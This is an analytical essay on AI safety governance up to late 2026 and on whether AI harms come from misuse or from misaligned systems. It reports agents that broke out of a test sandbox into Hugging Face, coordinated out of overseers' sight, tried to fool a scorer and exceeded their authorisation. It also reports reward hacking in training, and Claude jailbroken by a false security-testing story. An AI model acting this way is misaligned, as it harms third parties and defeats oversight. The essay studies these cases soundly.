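In its first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised stronger protections for a model that either made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or showed early signs of being able to act on its own.

On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report safety tests on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. The reporting rules targeted models that might pose serious risks, for example by helping non-experts make weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

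Two days later, governments met at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China and the United States signed it. A commenter in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a forum discussion, gave the wording "maybe B+" and pointed out that it did not mention an AI takeover or human extinction.

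OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The company planned to measure catastrophic risks repeatedly, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Anthropic had promised tests at every fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's schedule, because a dangerous ability might appear over a threefold increase, between two of Anthropic's tests. It based this on research in which a new ability had emerged fully over a fivefold increase. More frequent tests would help against both misuse and loss of control, as long as the testers knew which ability to look for.

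Other companies copied these policies. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a group that tests AI systems. Twelve had published a policy when METR counted in 2025.

### The word "safety" goes out of fashion

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation removed the reporting rules for both misuse and loss of control. Less than a month later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

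The new name appeared to put misuse first. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary Peter Kyle explained the change with examples of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve someone who means harm (Kyle, 2025). In 2023 the government had given the institute subjects ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new direction a significant departure from that earlier range.

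Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ministers explicitly ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), the government still warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The change of name is therefore good evidence of how ministers wanted to explain AI risk to the public, but it does little to show that the institute stopped studying control.

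The American government renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That phrase favours work on misuse over work on loss of control, because nobody can demonstrate a takeover by a machine that does not exist.

### Did misuse dominate the rules?

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that their general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the code names four risks that a company has to examine, and loss of control is one of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with this code and with Californian law, uses the same four.

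The table lists the categories in the European code, California's law and OpenAI's two frameworks. A category counts as "both" if a malicious person and the system itself could each plausibly cause the harm.

| Where it appears | Category | Misuse or loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tracked list | Biological and chemical weapons | Misuse |
| | Cybersecurity | Both |
| | AI that improves AI | Loss of control |
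| OpenAI's research list | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Misuse |
| | Copying itself and surviving unaided | Both |
| | Long plans without human direction | Loss of control |
| | Sandbagging | Loss of control |
| | Undermining safeguards | Loss of control |
| The European code and OpenAI's governance framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| | Cyberattacks | Both |
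| | Harmful manipulation | Both |
| | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| California's law | Expert help with such weapons | Misuse |
| | Cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight | Both |
| | Evading its developer's or user's control | Loss of control |

In this table, misuse could cause the harm in nine of the fifteen categories, and loss of control could in eleven. The exact numbers matter little, because some of the judgements are debatable and the same danger appears in several rows. But the rules clearly still addressed loss of control.

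Misuse looks more dominant when judged by what a company has to do. Of the six OpenAI categories that involve loss of control, four are on its research list, where the required response is less definite. On the tracked list, OpenAI has to protect against malicious users once biological, chemical or cyber abilities reach the High level. When AI's ability to improve AI reaches High, OpenAI has to tighten security, for instance against theft, but that level does not in itself require safeguards against misalignment.

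*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found that cybersecurity was probably the only category in which a High capability rating triggered safeguards against a misaligned model. Some doubt is reasonable because OpenAI elsewhere lists a report on such safeguards as a possible response to a High rating in any tracked category. Misuse therefore dominated the safeguards that companies had to have ready and the way ministers talked about them, but not the lists of dangers.

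### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cyber levels show how a threshold works. A model is High if it removes the obstacles that limit how many cyberattacks people can carry out, for example by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and works out how to exploit them, without human help.
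- It invents and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

To decide which level a model has reached, OpenAI first runs automated tests with passing scores it set in advance. A staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and may ask for a slower investigation by human experts. The group then recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. The test scores make the levels look more precise than they are, because someone has to judge what counts as "many" systems or a "well-defended" target.

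OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and said this was a precaution. By August it had a more capable model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, though it had not made a final decision. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would ask government agencies and independent groups to test the model. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Two days later it began a limited release, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

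In 2025 OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached its Critical threshold until it had worked out suitable safeguards, and it expected to update its framework before any model did. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The threshold did lead the company to pause some work, which a general promise to be careful might not have done. But OpenAI had to design part of its response when the danger was already close.

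The rules also allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change adds little to the overall risk, and remain more careful than its rival. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework. If the rival's model is already helping attackers, refusing the same requests may achieve little. That reasoning works less well for loss of control, because a rival's badly controlled model does not make a company's own model any safer to run.

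At OpenAI's Critical level, the same test is relevant to both misuse and loss of control. A criminal could tell a model at that level what to attack, or the model could attack something nobody had told it to. OpenAI lists its own computers among the possible targets, and warned in 2025 that a model able to evade the company's monitoring could make every other risk harder for the company to notice.

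### Checks move into training

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that incident and Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks.

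In September, the head of Anthropic went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He listed loss of control as the first risk, followed by misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and then economic disruption. The order may mean little by itself, but his main proposal is more telling, because slowing model improvement addresses a danger that refusing customers' requests cannot remove.

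Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes what he wanted:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

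OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why anyone should let the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Others doubted that anyone could enforce a speed limit on AI development. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compared the proposal with Cold War treaties. Satellites could count missiles, and in 1963 countries banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where tests were hard to detect. From outside, a data centre training a more powerful successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. The article also described a tension in asking the United States to slow down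 while widening its lead over China. Measurement had helped to put misuse first, and the difficulty of measuring what data centres were doing was now the main obstacle to a treaty about control. Evaluators inside the companies might solve part of the problem, but a rival state would have to let them in.

### Safety cases and a voluntary accord

On 28 September OpenAI called for structured safety documents before a company continues any reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends that these documents eventually become safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

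With a threshold, work continues unless testers find a dangerous ability, whereas a safety case requires the company to give positive reasons to think that the work is safe. Safety cases suit loss of control better, because a model's good behavior in a test is weak evidence that it is safe. But a company can write a persuasive safety case for a model it does not understand, and OpenAI admits that AI will be harder to assess rigorously than an aircraft or a reactor.

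OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days in September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By November it had introduced safety cases and was demanding stronger evidence of alignment during training. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these requirements slowed its releases.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Amodei welcomed such efforts but also argued that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its promises, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported.

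### What should a law allow officials to stop?

Anthropic was already showing members of Congress a draft law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Officials could block the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the government, and companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

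The draft gives loss of control the same standing as two familiar kinds of attack, but it is difficult to show that a loss of control is "imminent." An evaluator can show that a model going on sale next week will explain how to make a weapon. Showing that a model with odd goals will soon escape is much harder, and by the time anyone can, it may be too late to stop the model.

On 30 November, Amodei suggested giving officials a broader power. According to InfoCom, he now wanted them to be able to block training as well as use when a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety. They would not have to wait for a particular disaster to become imminent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the sequel to his essay, discusses misuse and loss of control side by side. He writes that whether people can misuse a model depends on the developer's safeguards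 and tests, while keeping control of it depends on careful training, being able to see what is happening inside it, and a willingness to hold it back.

The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) describes another of Amodei's proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use an advanced new model to develop its successors. If each generation took 120 days to build and all work on the next one stopped during the wait, a 90-day rule would stretch this to 210 days. The 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try for itself would stretch it to 134. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Anthropic also postponed the next model's training by at least six weeks, and said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

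OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company warned that even a machine that tries to do what people want might be hard to control if nobody can understand it. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor the model.

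For this they need an agreed measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies would have to use the same text and divide it in the same way for their results to be comparable. It also measures little of what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A model could become much better at breaking into computers, or at deceiving its owners, while its perplexity hardly changed.

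Some politicians thought pacing was not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei still considered a full stop impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. Congress had done little about any of these ideas by the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought this could change once the Democrats took control of both houses in January, though Trump might well resist.

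## Has harm so far come from malicious users or from the systems?

Harm so far has come from both malicious users and the systems themselves. People have used AI systems to break into companies and government agencies, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have broken into organisations that nobody told them to attack. This harm is smaller than the catastrophes discussed in the early debate. By December 2026 nobody had used AI to kill people on a vast scale, and no AI had permanently escaped human control.

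### Spies with a chatbot

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model, Claude. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, after the group told it that it was helping a security firm test defences.

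This is plainly misuse, because the spies intended the harm and Claude pursued the task they gave it. Anthropic's safeguards failed to detect a false story. A model that followed its users' orders more reliably would only have helped the spies.

There are good reasons to doubt how much the AI added. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and outside security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for them to check the account. The figure of 80 to 90% is Claude's share of the work, but people still chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic also reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have login details that did not work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and a state with plenty of hackers might have managed those without Claude, though it would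 have needed more staff.

None of this suggests that the espionage campaign was imaginary, and other evidence also suggests it was real. By the third quarter of 2026, Google's threat researchers had reported that attackers had automated much of their search for weaknesses and their theft of passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026). But nobody can rerun the campaign without Claude to see what difference Claude made.

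### Could a chatbot turn a beginner into a virologist?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial to make that comparison in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus commonly used in gene therapy.

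The study randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

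With only nine successes, the trial is weak evidence that AI was no help. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Success was rarer than that, so a trial of this size would miss a real doubling of the odds about two times in three.

Other results favoured the AI group. About 69% of its members learned to grow cells, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

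If 20% of beginners can do a task with the internet alone, the best guess is that 28% could do it with AI, but the trial is compatible with anything from 15% to 52%. AI could therefore hinder beginners or more than double the number who succeed. Under the statistical model, the chance that AI helps at all is about 86%. Hong and colleagues did this analysis after finding that their planned one had too little data, which is another reason to treat the estimate cautiously.

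AI helped beginners much more with computer-based biology problems than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to compare odds, and the percentages differ by a factor of about 3.5.) In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching somebody do it. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences, and beginners had little chance of noticing.

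The trial is fairly good evidence that chatbots did not give beginners the skills of virologists in the summer of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about later models, because the participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, which were several generations old by the end of 2026. Newer systems may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back, and users have had more practice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

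Participants in the trial also did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attacker would have a harder time than they did. But the trial left out trained biologists, who can tell a good answer from a bad one and might gain more from AI than beginners do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

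According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The agents found a way out to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on parts of Hugging Face's production systems, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. They went from initial access to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

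OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research to find out why, and they spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

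Many of these agents had been attempting impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program by using one particular flaw, and some of the flaws cannot be used that way. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that ExploitGym accepts as proof of success. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the codes. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the codes they already had. Instead they spent the next few days looking for a way to fool the scorer they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search.

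METR used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. Of these agents, 97 wanted to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's report instead emphasizes that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR's investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

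There is no sign that the agents were trying to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

This is close to what the early writers meant by indifference. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Hugging Face might hold something useful. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample also sought credentials or computing infrastructure more generally, as Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence would predict. The agents had also read the rules, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". METR found that ethical hesitation very rarely held them back. Yudkowsky had argued that a machine could understand what its makers meant without being motivated to do it.

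Other behaviour fits the early picture less well. Agents often gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the rest. In one case, other agents told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". An agent that values only its own success would not give up its chance this way, though one that also values others' success might. The early writers mostly imagined a single machine and said little about groups. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and thinks this training probably also encouraged the agents to set up unofficial channels.

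OpenAI's staff also made serious mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. When an alert on 27 June led staff to the improvised message board, the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. They closed the gap and restarted the cyber tests two days later. OpenAI did not notice further trouble until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. By then agents had also gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

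The cause goes back further than these mistakes, to training, when OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating without realising it. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI had meant to reward skill but had rewarded passing by any means, the kind of error Yudkowsky illustrated with the tank story.

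Both companies could stop the agents once they knew about them, so this was not a full loss of control. OpenAI also reports that its models became over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during the test when it gave them the same instructions and surrounding software as its commercial products. That suggests ordinary precautions make such attacks by present models much less likely, though the result is preliminary and comes from the company itself.

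METR's inquiry was also limited. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to answer these questions, among others. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

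### Other cases

Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Help Net Security reports that a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. Nobody seems to have intended harm here either, and the models were working on their assigned exercise. The human error was simpler than OpenAI's, and a better checklist might have caught it.

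In September an OpenAI agent got past the controls on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). There was no sign that it reached patient records.

In other cases it is hard to tell whether a person was behind the attack. Spain's data protection authority reported its first case of a breach blamed on an AI agent acting on its own. The agent had changed personal records and reached invoices. The authority's deputy director stressed that the information came from the affected company and needed more analysis. In December an AI agent tried to steal credentials for the cloud systems of Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous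 AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

An attacker is "autonomous" if it had little help from people during the attack, whether or not somebody sent it. Claude did most of the spies' work in 2025 by itself, but they were still misusing it. The intruder at Hugging Face had no malicious owner, but the company could not have known that for five days.

Some harm is accidental, caused by neither misuse nor misalignment. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a case in which a Meta worker used an AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and exposed company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. A person could have given the same bad advice.

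### What can a count of incidents tell us?

By a simple count, there have been far more cases of misuse than of harm from the systems themselves. An online catalogue of security research lists 37 labels for the groups in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report alone. There are only a handful of known cases of agents attacking outsiders on their own initiative.

The number of known incidents of each kind depends heavily on who is looking. AI companies employ teams to search their customers' activity for crime, but outsiders cannot search the companies' internal tests, so they usually learn about a misbehaving agent only if the company tells them or a victim notices. It is also unclear what counts as a single incident, so the Hugging Face attack could be counted as one or as 700.

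A perfect count would still not rank the two dangers as causes of extinction. For that we also need to know how likely each kind of incident is to grow into a disaster that kills everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 serious cases of misuse a year, each with a one in ten million chance of ending that way, and only 10 serious cases of misalignment, each with a chance of one in ten thousand. The yearly risks are

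$$1{,}000 \times 10^{-7} = 0.01\% \quad \text{and} \quad 10 \times 10^{-4} = 0.1\%$$

Under these guesses, misuse is a hundred times as common as harm from the systems themselves but poses a tenth of the total danger. Different guesses about escalation could make misuse the greater danger. We can't use past incidents to determine which guesses are right, because none escalated to extinction and nobody would be left to record one that did.

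Airlines and their regulators learn a lot from near misses, but they also have records of real crashes, so they can see which kinds of near miss lead to crashes. Nobody has comparable records for AI. AI systems are also changing quickly, so the chance of escalation may be quite different next year from what it was last year.

The early argument was also about machines far more capable than people, which the agents of 2026 were not. Both sides of the old debate would expect people to catch a weaker system with the wrong goal and switch it off. Hugging Face's survival is therefore weak evidence for either side.

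The incidents are more useful as evidence about particular steps in the argument. The Hugging Face attack bears on whether builders can steer their systems. A rich company with a large safety staff trained agents that pursued the wrong thing, and the company took weeks to understand what they were doing. That should lower confidence that good intentions and ordinary care are enough. The espionage campaign shows that capable, well-funded people will turn AI against others, but spies want secrets they can use, which gives them a reason not to destroy the world. Neither case is much evidence of what a superintelligence with the wrong goals would do.

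The same incident can also be evidence of both dangers. OpenAI's technical report predicts that criminals will soon copy what the company's agents did by accident and send groups of cooperating agents against targets of their own choosing.

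## Does the control problem hide the people behind AI harms?

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, but people at OpenAI had trained the agents, switched off some of their safeguards and restarted the tests after finding signs of trouble. Critics have complained for years that writing about the control problem directs attention to the machine and away from people like these. They make three separate charges:

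- Talk of runaway machines diverts attention from harm that AI is already doing.
- It lets companies escape responsibility for what they build.
- It ignores people who would use an obedient AI to seize power.

A critic can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others. For example, newspapers might cover present harms thoroughly and still put too little blame on companies. An AI-assisted coup would be human misuse, but it is as much a prediction as a runaway machine is.

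### Strawberry fields

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made an early version of the charge that the control problem diverts attention from the people behind AI harms in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries so single-mindedly that it covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because they already ran companies that behave this way. Start-ups also try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors, and the market does not reward their managers for asking whether that is a good idea. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the repayments from their earnings.

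Chiang thought that fears of superintelligence were "probably genuine", but that working out how to make an AI friendly was more fun than working out how to regulate an industry. He rejected the theory that Google and Facebook were spreading these fears to distract people from what they did with personal data. If that were true, Mark Zuckerberg should have been giving the loudest warnings, but he was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang was much more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence.

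Scott Alexander replied a month later in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligences might both pursue a goal and ignore nearly everything else people value, but denied that this similarity was evidence against the danger. He wrote that fusion power plants resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He also pointed out that the theory came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took an interest later. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) traces the general fear back further, to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863.

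Alexander is right about the logic, and Chiang's comparison may even support the view he criticizes. Chiang found it odd that a machine could be brilliant and never question its own plan, until he noticed that companies do this all the time. Alexander's example is Facebook, whose employees all know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, though the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. So a company can understand what people want and not pursue it, as Yudkowsky had argued an AI could.

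Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point of Chiang's essay, which they took to be about capitalism. If they were right, the essay is a good reason to worry about companies, but it doesn't show that we should worry less about machines. One reader thought the two worries belonged together, because a company that puts money first is the most likely to build a dangerous AI.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

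In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote the paper, objected in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

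They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it ignored what was already happening. Companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining a great deal of power. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring harms under way was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

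Talk of superintelligence might divert attention from other AI harms. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, though that does not make superintelligence the greatest risk. Researchers can test whether people who hear about extinction do care less about bias or lost jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits,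 and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. These are the main effects of the headlines about existential risk:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
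|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
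| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted the P values because about three or four of those hypotheses would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if every effect were zero.

The headlines reliably made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The only result in the table that suggests diversion is the fall of 0.42 in the expected impact of immediate harm. That fall narrowly misses significance at the 5% level, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The simple average of the two results is a fall of roughly 0.15 on a ten-point scale. People in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

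This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop people from caring about present harms. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats it as proof that the diversion claim "simply is not true", but the study can't prove that. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

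However, people can worry about two risks at once, while a foundation that spends money on one cannot spend the same money on the other. Diversion could also happen before anyone reads the news, because an editor with room for one story about AI may choose the one about extinction. The experiment did not test this, since the control group was not given a story about bias in place of the one about extinction. The participants were also members of the public, not legislators or grant-makers. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about support for AI policies and about signing a petition, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

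Even a record of what legislators did could be misread, because present harms can get a smaller share of the debate but more time. Suppose a parliament spends 20 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. Fear of extinction then leads it to spend 50 hours, half of them on extinction. Present harms now get only half of the debate, but 25 hours instead of 20. If the total had stayed at 20 hours and been split the same way, they would have lost 10 hours. To prove diversion, a critic has to show that the total time or money for present harms fell, or that it would otherwise have grown more.

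People with power were discussing existential risk in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of doomsday, mentions discussions in the White House and 10 Downing Street. But ministers did not rule out work on bias at the British AI institute until 2025, when they were emphasising crime and national security. If anything, concern about misuse displaced that work.

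### How should anyone rank a speculative danger?

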